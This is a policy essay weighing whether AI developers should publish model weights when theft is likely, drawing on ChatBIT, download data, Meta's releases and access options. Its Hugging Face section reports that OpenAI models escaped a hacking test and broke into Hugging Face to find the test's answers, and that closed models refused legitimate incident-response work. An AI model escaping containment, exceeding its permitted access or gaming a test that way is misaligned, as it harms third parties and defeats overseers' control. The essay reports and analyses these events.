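The best-known example of a rival using a published American model is ChatBIT, an experimental Chinese military assistant. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 1 November 2024) described a paper by six researchers who had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. Some of them came from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The team hoped to use ChatBIT later for strategic planning and command decisions. Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it could do little to stop it.

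*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes other projects. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In a simulation, this raised the scores of their jamming strategies by roughly 25 to 31 per cent. A team at the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in military exercises, and researchers in the city of Yueqing studied similar models for police work.

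There is little evidence that ChatBIT performed well. Pomfret and Pang report that the paper claimed it outperformed models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. Cheung shows that the comparison was with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, whose own developers had supplied the 90 per cent figure. The tests included BLEU and ROUGE, which mostly measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and the questions were of the kind ChatBIT had been trained to answer. Its additional training used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not establish what ChatBIT could do or whether anyone had put it into service.

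The model underlying ChatBIT was also old. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* identifies it as the first Llama, from early 2023, and calls it "ancient by AI standards". Reuters calls it Llama 2 but gives its release date as February 2023, which fits the first Llama. If Just Security is right, the weights are the ones that leaked in 2023, so ChatBIT may be an example of what follows a leak.

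These replies are good reasons not to treat ChatBIT as a military breakthrough. They are a weaker defence of publishing a leading model, since ChatBIT was unimpressive partly because the first Llama was. ChatBIT also illustrates how widely a freely available model spreads. Staff from two civilian universities worked on it with the army's researchers, and the team described it in a journal. An intelligence service would be unlikely to allow either with a model it had stolen.

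Commercial use mattered more at the time. According to the South China Morning Post, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told Premier Li Qiang in March 2024 that most Chinese language models were built on Llama. They called this "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". Mendoza (2024), in Semafor, presented the warning as a sign that China was falling behind. The researchers' claim calls for some caution because "built on Llama" can mean anything from copying its architecture to continuing to train its weights, and the Yi-34B dispute shows how easily people confuse the two. The academy also had an interest in telling the premier that Chinese research needed support.

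If Chinese firms relied heavily on Llama, its publication gave them something useful that a secret theft could not have. It is impossible to say how much faster this made them. By December 2024, the best Chinese open model had overtaken the best American one on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Chinese developers might have done this without Llama, but later.

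### American use of Chinese models

Since then the flow has largely reversed. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models that AI researchers use in their papers. Among papers that use a single model family, Chinese families account for 60.5 per cent of the open-weight choices.

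| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Downloads of the most popular family | Qwen, 942 million | Llama, 476 million |
| Share of newly adapted versions, February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | Llama, 11% |
| Share of single-family research papers | Qwen, 22.0% | Gemma (Google), 1.9%; GPT-OSS (OpenAI), 0.7% |

Lambert and Brand campaign for more investment in American open models, so alarming figures help their case, but they acknowledge the weaknesses in their data. Automated systems inflate download counts by fetching the same file repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds only one download. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads, and the leading models are at least a hundred times larger. *Economies of Open Intelligence*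 (2025), which covers a wider range of models, including video generators, puts China's share of a year's downloads at only 17.1 per cent, which still exceeded the United States' share for the first time.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models on various hosts, come closer to measuring actual use. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models' share of the text processed by the most-used open models there rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most companies do, and Axios notes that Chinese models can cost up to 50 times less. The figures also leave out closed models.

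These figures don't measure how many American companies use Chinese models, because they are broken down by where a model's developer is headquartered, not by where its users are. The public evidence on American firms consists of individual cases, such as Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash. Those cases are enough to show that firms will readily build on models published in another country, even when the two governments are rivals.

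Chinese developers get something in return for publishing their models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists goodwill abroad, attention from investors and potential staff, and more business for Chinese cloud companies. Publication also helps with China's chip shortage, because a developer without enough chips to both serve its users and train its next model can let foreign companies run the current one on their own hardware. Moonshot and Alibaba have asked outside hosting companies for a share of the revenue, so developers no longer have to give a model away in order to publish it.

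### The case that openness sustains a lead

Zuckerberg and Thompson would object that a country's lead depends on how fast it moves, not on what each side acquires, and that it moves faster when more people can work on its models. Outsiders adapt a published model, find its faults and make it cheaper to run. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* explains that Meta expected to use these improvements in its own systems, which would then get better more quickly and cheaply. A rival could download each model too, but American companies would already be working on the next. Thompson thought that America would lose if it tried to compete through control, because it "will never out-China China", but that China's state-centred system could not keep up with an open American industry.

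A second argument is that publishing weights helps American models get adopted abroad. Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model and will build on someone else's, so Just Security urges policymakers to ask whether the world should rely on American models or Chinese ones. The country that supplies them can expect strategic advantages. Sexton, in *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative*, a paper for the Washington think tank Third Way, makes the same case with Android, the phone operating system that Google published and 3.9 billion people use. Largely because of Android, almost every smartphone in the world runs American-made software. Sexton fears that if Chinese models fill that role in AI, they will spread the Chinese Communist Party's views. He also thinks it is practically impossible to keep closed models from Chinese spies and distillers indefinitely, so secrecy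 would reduce adoption and protect the models only temporarily.

Good evidence suggests that other governments see adoption this way. The researchers who briefed Li Qiang regarded China's use of Llama as a weakness, although Llama was free. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. The Yi-34B dispute, a smaller example, began when a user asked 01.AI, a Chinese competitor of Meta, to rename two components so that its model would work with software written for Llama, which had become the standard.

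Zuckerberg's third argument, also from the 2024 letter, is that publishing any one model gives away little, because AI development is so competitive that the next best models are never far behind. A rival would gain only the published model's small lead over them.

### Whether openness makes a country faster

A faster pace lengthens a lead only if the publisher's country speeds up more than its rival. But the rival can also download the model and the improvements that outsiders publish. If openness helps both countries equally, everyone gets better AI sooner and the lead stays roughly the same. That may be a good result, but it isn't what Zuckerberg and Thompson promised.

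McKay doubts that improvements return to the original developer as easily as advocates suggest. Contributors to an ordinary open software project can merge their changes into a shared version, but there is no simple way to merge thousands of separately adapted copies of Llama. He also points to Apple and Nvidia, which have led their industries for years while keeping their central technology private. These two examples are weak evidence about AI, but they show that innovation doesn't always need openness.

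Meta's own record does not support its case. In August 2024 Llama was the base for 44 per cent of newly adapted open models, so no developer had more outside help. Two years later the Florida radio station WDBO reported that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had kept their best models closed. Meta may have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to openness, but a large community of outside developers was evidently not enough to keep it at the front.

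The Chinese record is more favourable. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models, learn from one another's, and have stayed within months of the American leaders despite having far fewer chips. Openness may well have helped them, but following is also easier than leading, and some of them may have distilled American models. Thompson thought of openness as an American strength that China could not match, but Chinese companies have since become the main publishers of leading open models, which also weakens his argument.

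### How much adoption is worth

Llama's history suggests that the benefits of adoption can disappear quickly. Its share of newly adapted models fell from 44 to 11 per cent in a year and a half, as developers moved to Qwen. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later, although Lambert and Brand received data only for each month's ten most-used models and might have missed a small remainder. Llama kept about a tenth of new adaptations despite few new releases, so some users stay with a model they know.

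The Android comparison is weakest here because customers can switch language models more easily than phone systems. A phone owner who leaves Android loses apps, and developers write apps for the system that has the most owners. A company that uses a language model mostly sends it text and receives text back. When it changes models, it may have to revise its instructions and repeat its tests, but it can often do that in weeks. An example in Sexton's account also supports the other side. Huawei built its closed operating system, HarmonyOS, on Android, so Google's openness helped a Chinese company under American sanctions develop a replacement.

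A developer also doesn't have to publish its most capable model to win adoption. Qwen owes much of its popularity to small models. In February 2026 six of them, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each, had about as many downloads as all the models of six competing organisations, including OpenAI and Nvidia. People can run models of that size on ordinary computers. A country could therefore win much of the adoption that Just Security and Sexton want while keeping its best models closed. It could not win all of it, because the Chinese models that American companies use for demanding work such as programming are large.

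If most of the world comes to rely on Chinese models, American companies will lose customers and influence. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's bet on frontier models could already be losing ground to the cheaper alternative. Preventing that loss would be a good reason to publish competitive American models, whether or not anyone steals closed ones.

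### When there is little to give away

Zuckerberg's claim about a close race is correct as long as the race is close, because publishing an American model lets Chinese firms make up however many months they are behind. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on most measures in 2026, and Zuckerberg called a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" in his essay that year.

His claim also concerns one model at a time. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and publishes every model as soon as it is finished. Chinese firms would catch up on each release day and could continue training from there, as Cursor did with Kimi. The developer would keep its data, chips, staff and unfinished successor, so it would probably be first again with the next model. Between releases, though, its customers could choose a Chinese version of its model, perhaps an improved one.

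A developer that is behind has no such lead to lose and may gain a good deal, because free models draw attention and can take business from the leaders. Platformer suggests that Meta might use Llama to hold back OpenAI by giving away what OpenAI sells. This would cost Meta little because it did not sell subscriptions to its own AI. Newcomers are in a similar position. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, introduced itself in July 2026 with an open-weight model. Most Chinese developers also publish from behind. Their success is good evidence that openness suits a challenger, but it cannot show what would happen if OpenAI or Anthropic published its best model.

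Meta's August 2026 release, Muse Glimmer, fits the same pattern. According to Reuters, it is smaller than rivals' leading models and runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 two weeks earlier, so Glimmer probably gave Chinese firms very little they didn't already have.

A company that trails its American rivals can still have a lead over Chinese firms. McKay observed in July 2024 that Llama 3.1 only matched or slightly surpassed GPT-4, which was then over a year old. But the best Chinese open models did not overtake the American ones on Arena until that December, so Meta may have given Chinese firms a better model than any Chinese one they could download, even while it trailed OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. That would reduce the United States'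 lead only if Muse Spark can do something important that the best Chinese models cannot.

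## What withholding costs honest users, and the options in between

The theft argument depends on the assumptions that lawful users lose a good deal when a developer keeps its weights private, and that only publication can make up the loss. Even if theft is likely, both assumptions need separate support. Lawful users can usually pay to use a leading model through the developer's service, and they can download an older or weaker model from someone else. They lose only what these two substitutes fail to provide.

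### What a service does not provide

Some users need a model on their own machines, perhaps because their records cannot leave the premises or their internet connection is unreliable. Tse and colleagues list both uses among the benefits of open weights. A closed provider can reduce the first problem by promising confidentiality. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what users share. But a provider that cannot see requests cannot notice abuse, so a fully private service gives up some of the control that makes closed models easier to police.

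Other users want to change the model more deeply than a service allows. They may want to adapt it to a language with too few speakers to interest the developer, or build a new product on it, as Cursor did with Kimi. Thezvi adds training other models and generating synthetic training data, which he calls legitimate uses that OpenAI and Anthropic don't want their customers to pursue. He expected these to be the main practical uses of Llama 3.1 405B, because people who only wanted answers could get better ones from a closed service.

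Withholding a model's weights prevents researchers from studying how those numbers produce its behaviour, which they cannot do by sending it questions. Outsiders also need the weights to check many of a developer's claims independently. Tse and colleagues concede that the weights alone are not enough to repeat the training, which also requires the data and the code.

Price is a weaker objection to withholding weights than it seems. Open models are often much cheaper per task, as The Decoder notes of the British hacking tests, but running one privately saves money only at scale. Meta said that hosting Llama 3.1 would cost half as much as using GPT-4o. Alyssa Vance, quoted by thezvi, replied that this held only for a company with millions of dollars of hardware, a full-time engineering team and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock. Smaller customers save by paying a company to host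 the model for them. Many businesses evidently think the best closed models are worth the money. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic's business customers keep paying premium prices despite complaints about cost and restrictions.

The best evidence that withholding seriously burdens honest users comes from cases where a supplier withdraws a service. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a protest letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed. He told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do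 defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). When the ban ended weeks later, Fable 5 returned for general use, but SecurityWeek's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude Models After Cybersecurity Alarm* reports that Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the federal government had approved.

Customers who had downloaded the weights could have kept working throughout, but the government could not have withheld the models from anyone while it examined the models' hacking abilities. Published weights protect users from losing a model because no one can recall it, so a developer cannot offer that protection and keep the ability to recall the model.

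### How much a slightly older model makes up for

Withholding one leading model causes only part of these losses, because lawful users can download other models. Nvidia and the other companies that signed the July 2026 open letter recommend using the most capable models for "genuine frontier problems" and efficient, specialised ones for everything else. If they are right, most lawful work that needs weights can be done with less capable models.

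Open models trail closed ones by months, which also limits what publication can add. If an equally good model will be public in four months, publishing today gives both universities and criminals access four months earlier. An advocate who says a release will do little harm because people can already download an equivalent model must accept that it will also do little good for lawful users, except those who cannot or will not use a Chinese model. The argument about theft avoids this difficulty because a university cannot use a copy held by a foreign intelligence agency, so it would still benefit from publication.

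The largest remaining loss falls on people who need the weights of the most capable models. Researchers who want to study the internals of the newest models clearly belong to this group, because older models can't replace them. Advocates of release often include security teams too, and their main example since July 2026 has been Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July. An AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several of the company's internal systems. It left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted to use AI models to work out from the log what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched, and which activity was a decoy.

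Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that its staff had first tried leading models through commercial services. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and, by its own account, finished in hours what would usually take days. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the company said in a later report that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work.

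OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the attack came from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which had escaped from a test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. These were closed models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for the test. Safeguards on other closed models hindered the defence.

"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. His business depends on open models, but the events support his claim. They do not show that developers should publish their strongest models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, although it was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking and CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December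 2025. Hugging Face lacked permission to use the better models, and a developer can grant that while keeping the weights.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This is an argument for loosening the safeguards on a hosted service. Platformer reports that some of those limits came from the administration itself, which made companies restrict their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release.

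Zuckerberg's August essay cites the same incident as an example of a company relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face's disclosure describes using GLM-5.2 to analyse the log, but doesn't mention using it to patch anything. The difference matters because the newest models' biggest advantage is in finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which is more demanding than reading a log.

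Better access for defenders would have solved part of Hugging Face's problem. OpenAI added the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the attack. Anthropic now runs a Cyber Verification Program with a tier for defenders that covers incident response and malware analysis. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers may apply. Advance approval might have removed most of the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have sent the stolen credentials recorded in the log to an outside company.

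A team also cannot count on getting approval during an emergency. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, advises security teams to test an open-weight model before they need one. Writing on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, he says they should not treat an exception process as their fallback. Hugging Face gave similar advice, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

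The case is therefore good evidence that defenders need a competent model they can run themselves. In July 2026 they had one only because a Chinese company had published it. If Chinese developers stop publishing their models, as Alibaba did with its newest Qwen, the same reasoning would support releasing an American replacement of about the same quality.

### Options between secrecy and publication

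Developers can reduce most of these burdens without publishing their best weights. Each option leaves someone out, and theft affects each differently.

| Option | Burden it removes | Whom it leaves out | If a state steals the model anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Much of the need to adapt the model | Users whose data cannot leave their premises, and researchers who need to see the weights | Everyone except the thief still needs an account |
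| Access for vetted researchers and defenders | Refusals of legitimate security work, and some limits on research | Anyone the developer turns down, or who applies too late | Defenders can work with the same model as the thief |
| Sharing weights with allies | Allied governments' dependence on a foreign service | Most firms and universities, and all other countries | Allies keep up with the thief, but every extra copy can leak |
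| Publication after a delay | All of them, eventually | Users who need the newest model now | The thief has a head start, and other attackers have to wait |
| Publication of weaker models | Most needs for privacy, adaptation and independence | Users who need the strongest model on their own machines | The thief alone has the stronger model |
| Stronger security for the weights | None directly | Everyone who needs a copy | It has failed for this model, but may protect the next |

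With hosted fine-tuning, customers get their own version of the model without receiving its weights, and the developer can shut down a version plainly made to cause harm.

Vetted access becomes more valuable if theft succeeds. A state that has stolen a model can run it without safeguards, while a hospital's security team using the public service may have its requests blocked. The prospect of theft is a good reason to give vetted defenders the model without those safeguards, but not to publish the weights, which would also give it to criminals.

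Developers could also give approved users the weights, an option Tse and colleagues call controlled download. This solves the privacy and adaptation problems for those users, but they then have to guard the weights, and the first Llama model leaked after Meta distributed it this way.

Sharing with allied governments has the same weakness. If five governments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their copy in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The extra copies give nothing new to a rival state that already has the model, but a careless ally might lose one to a criminal group that could never have stolen the model from the developer.

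Allies have reason to want their own copies, since the June order cut off their citizens along with everyone else's. The closest current proposal, from Zuckerberg, is narrower. He wants leading developers to give the US government checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) and lend it engineers who can use them to find and fix flaws in critical systems. He doesn't specify whether officials would hold the files, and he doesn't extend the proposal to other governments.

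Z.ai tried delayed publication with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, then paying customers got access, and the company published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations. It makes more sense to end such a delay after a particular event than on a fixed date. The event could be a rival's publication of an equally capable model or the repair of the flaws that defenders have found. By then the model may have lost much of its commercial appeal, but it would still be useful for research and private work.

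Publishing weaker models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta did with Muse Glimmer, reaches the most people. Tse and colleagues would permit full release if the risk stays acceptable even after hostile users alter the model. They also warn that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up, so a developer that compares each new model only with its predecessor may end up publishing one it would once have refused to release.

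A developer could combine these options by publishing a modest model, selling access to its best one, and giving vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals. This would leave out people who need the strongest model on their own machines and cannot get approval. They have a real grievance, but a far smaller one than Zuckerberg described in 2024, when he compared open release with a world where every model was closed.

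### Guarding the file

Security doesn't directly help lawful users, but it determines how long the other options keep their advantage over publication. Lennart Heim points out that model weights are such large files that they are hard to steal unnoticed. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight. If the machines holding a model that size could send out no more than one megabyte a second, copying it through the network would take about 32 days. The thief would have to go unnoticed that whole time, even though the theft would be the only large outgoing transfer.

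A busy service would need a higher limit than that, which would shorten the time, and an employee might walk out with a disk. Heim said the aim should be to raise the barrier for attackers, and did not claim that this was easy. Thezvi adds that such protection will reduce efficiency somewhat, and asks whether companies will accept it unless they are forced to. He also quotes Arthur Breitman, who observed that China has failed to steal or copy several key military technologies, such as nuclear submarine propellers. That example undermines the broader claim that nobody can keep a secret, although a propeller design is very different from a file that thousands of servers have to load.

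Sharing a model more widely can also weaken its security, because every partner with a copy and every engineer with access is another target for spies. A company that wants to share its model broadly and still keep it secure should therefore prefer supervised access on its own machines to controlled download.

### Who chooses the approved users

Every option short of publishing the strongest weights leaves someone deciding who may use them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* objects that a few closed models would give a few providers control of critical technology, weaken competition and create "single points of failure". Customers would depend on a supplier and might lose what they had built on its model.

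Some evidence supports the worry that gatekeepers will favour the large and well connected. When Mythos 5 returned in the summer, it was available only to American organisations that officials had picked. Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in the industry, entered OpenAI's programme only after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems. A small foreign firm would be unlikely to get access sooner. Anthropic partly addresses this worry by accepting applications from individuals, though it still decides who qualifies.

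By August, 235 signatories had asked Washington in an open letter not to restrict open models (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They did not ask any company to publish its best model, and two of them, Google and OpenAI (which signed late), keep theirs closed. A reader can accept everything in the letter about competition and still think a particular model should stay private.

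Zuckerberg goes further in his August essay, writing that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and that restricting what individuals can use leads to centralisation. But his remedy is mostly a service. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and will publish "some" of its models. He also accepts what amounts to staged access, in which defenders will sometimes have more advanced models than the public and the government may need "some period of advantage" with new systems.

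Published weights limit a gatekeeper's power in one way that a service cannot, because no one can take them back. But a customer can also resist a supplier by threatening to leave, and a public model a few months behind the best closed models may be enough to make that threat credible. If those models were years ahead, or if a lead of a few months were enough to dominate an industry, an older public model would offer little protection and the objection would be much stronger.

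Dario Amodei replied to the letter in a statement that Anthropic published in late July. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He wrote that banning American firms from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing the models.

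He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. He considers publication of the weights irrelevant to that danger, since the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army. He wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. Against misuse, he proposes compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

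The signatories expect wider access to lead to better safeguards and quicker repairs, but he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions, and accepts that new training methods may make open-weight models safer.

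Amodei has a commercial interest in closed models, and most of the signatories have one in open models. His proposal at least applies to his own products. It would not stop a spy from taking a model before anyone had tested it, and it answers only part of the letter, because he does not respond to the warning about single points of failure. Compulsory tests would also create another gatekeeper. Zuckerberg raised a similar worry at the end of July about a voluntary testing scheme the White House was preparing. According to Il Foglio, he spoke of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies bend the rules in their own favour.

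Tests can show whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but not how much power a company should have over the people who depend on it. Someone who accepts Amodei's case for testing could therefore still want rules for the companies that run vetted access, such as published criteria and a right of appeal for rejected applicants.

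## Whether the premise is applied consistently

The theft argument assumes that spies are likely to steal model weights, but they could also steal a company's training code, unreleased products and customer records. Anyone who thinks likely theft makes secrecy pointless should either apply that reasoning to these as well or explain why the company should still guard them. They should also explain why the company should train a dangerous model at all if a hostile state will soon have a copy.

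Companies don't post their passwords online, even though a foreign intelligence service could probably get them. However skilled the spies are, companies still have good reasons for secrecy, because it keeps out everyone else and hardly any honest person would benefit from seeing the passwords.

An advocate who fails this test may still be right. A landlord who tells his tenants that locks are useless and then locks his own flat may be right about locks, but his tenants can reasonably suspect that he doesn't believe what he told them, or that he has another reason for locking up, such as owning something valuable. If he has another reason, they should ask whether it applies to them too. An AI developer's conduct can likewise reveal insincerity or an unstated premise, but readers still have to judge the argument on its merits.

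### Meta's releases since 2024

Meta has changed its release policy several times since Zuckerberg's letter.

| Date | What Meta did | What it said about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published the weights of Llama 3.1 but not the training data | Closing models would not keep them from China and would hurt smaller users |
| July 2025 | Announced that it would be more selective | Superintelligence would raise new safety concerns |
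| April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark as a closed model | It hoped to open future versions |
| August 2026 | Published Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | America needed to compete with Chinese open models, and a few companies should not control AI |
| October 2026 | Launched Muse Wonder as a closed model and published Muse Spark Open | The published model had passed its release criteria |

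Even in 2024 Meta did not publish everything a spy might take. Dataconomy notes that the company never released Llama's training datasets, which is one reason people dispute whether Llama counts as open source. Meta did describe many of its methods in a long technical paper.

The risk of theft does not explain what Meta chose to publish. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At roughly four bytes per token, the data takes up about 60,000 gigabytes, nearly 150 times the size of the largest model's weights at one byte each. A thief would have more trouble copying the data unnoticed, so an advocate could argue that secrecy still works for data. But training code takes up far less space than weights, and Lennart Heim considered code and ideas harder to protect. If Meta had based its decision on ease of theft, it would have published all of its training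 code before any weights. Competition and copyright are likelier reasons for keeping the data private. Platformer mentions lawsuits against Meta from creative workers whose work the company used in training.

In a July 2025 blog post on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about the risks, though he still wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). He had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe, so the post was not a complete reversal.

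His exception for dangerous models is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument about theft. Spies would want the weights of a superintelligent model far more than they wanted Llama's. If closing ordinary models cannot keep them from China, closing the most dangerous ones can't either. Closing those models could still keep them from criminals and weaker states, but that would mean secrecy is useful even when a top-tier state can defeat it.

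When Muse Spark appeared in April 2026, Meta offered it to outside developers only as a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. In August, Zuckerberg told Axios that Meta would resume some open releases now that its new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was up and running. This suggests that the reorganisation contributed to the pause in open releases.

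Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as it had promised in August, but later than it had suggested. Financial Express reported on the day of the announcement that the weights would follow "in the coming weeks". CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* dates the release to 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. The released version, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion weights and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because people can modify and run open-weight models on their own. The extra training makes sense only if Meta is concerned about what downloaders might do.

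Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market in August, but by the time Meta released its weights, the company had launched Muse Wonder, which it considers its most capable model yet, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*. The release probably gave Chinese programmers little. On one programming test in Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 85, according to the Arabic news site Arab48, though Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using software tools.

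Meta's commercial position had changed too. In 2024 Zuckerberg said, in a remark quoted by Nolan, that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to closed models. Meta now sells access to Muse Wonder, with subscriptions of up to $200 a month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies sell the same model for less. This explains Meta's decision to withhold them better than any change in the threat from spies, though safety may also have played a part.

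Zuckerberg also valued time differently when he argued against regulation, writing in his August essay that slowing American model releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. If a month matters that much, it is also worth making a rival spend a month stealing a model instead of downloading it at once. He had stopped using the theft argument by then, so he may have changed his mind about secrecy since 2024. But anyone who still uses the argument cannot treat short delays as important only when they affect American companies.

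### What Meta's own safety rules assume

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company revised the day before launching Muse Spark, sets out how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. Meta assigns each new leading model to one of three risk levels before adding safeguards. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with large-scale casualties. It is "critical" risk if just developing it could do the same, or if releasing it would make such a catastrophe possible and Meta could not reduce the risk.

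At both levels, Meta promises tighter control over access to the weights to prevent theft and tampering. But for critical models, it promises to prevent these only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification absent at the lower level. Meta may be admitting that it could not stop every attacker, but the wording also lets it decide that adequate protection costs too much.

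Under these rules, the likelihood of theft is not a reason for release. In judging hacking risks, Meta asks how much cheaper or faster an attack would become compared with a world without advanced AI, not one in which a rival state already has a stolen copy. Its scenarios also include attackers with little skill, whom the theft argument tends to leave out. When Meta tests the safeguards of a model it does not plan to publish, it takes into account that fewer people can reach the model and that its security measures keep others out. Meta therefore assumes that secrecy reduces risk.

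Under Meta's framework, a model can reach the critical level for chemical and biological risk partly because someone might steal its weights before release. The possibility of theft is therefore a reason for Meta's risk assessors to be more careful earlier.

### Andreessen's call to nationalise OpenAI

The investor Marc Andreessen drew a different conclusion from theft in a thread on Twitter, now X, in early March 2024. He asked readers to treat AI like the atomic technology of the 1940s, and he assumed that Chinese spies had thoroughly penetrated American AI laboratories and were downloading their research and code every night. He concluded that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*).

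Andreessen was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Hetzner reports that Andreessen later clarified that he did not want the government to step in. He wanted to show where the case for closed development would lead, and he called people like Khosla "AI authoritarians".

Andreessen may still have sincerely believed that spies were copying the laboratories' work. He could hold that belief and reject nationalisation because he rejected the comparison with the atomic bomb. His firm's later remarks about the impossibility of keeping AI secrets also suggest that he was sincere. But his irony does not refute someone who accepts both the comparison and the claim about spies, because if AI is as dangerous as an atomic bomb and China is copying it every night, taking control of the laboratories is a serious proposal.

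Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, agreed that a state could easily steal its technology. Two weeks later his company xAI published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, but kept the next version, Grok-1.5, closed. Musk may have had good commercial reasons for this, but he evidently did not think that easy theft made it pointless to keep a new model private.

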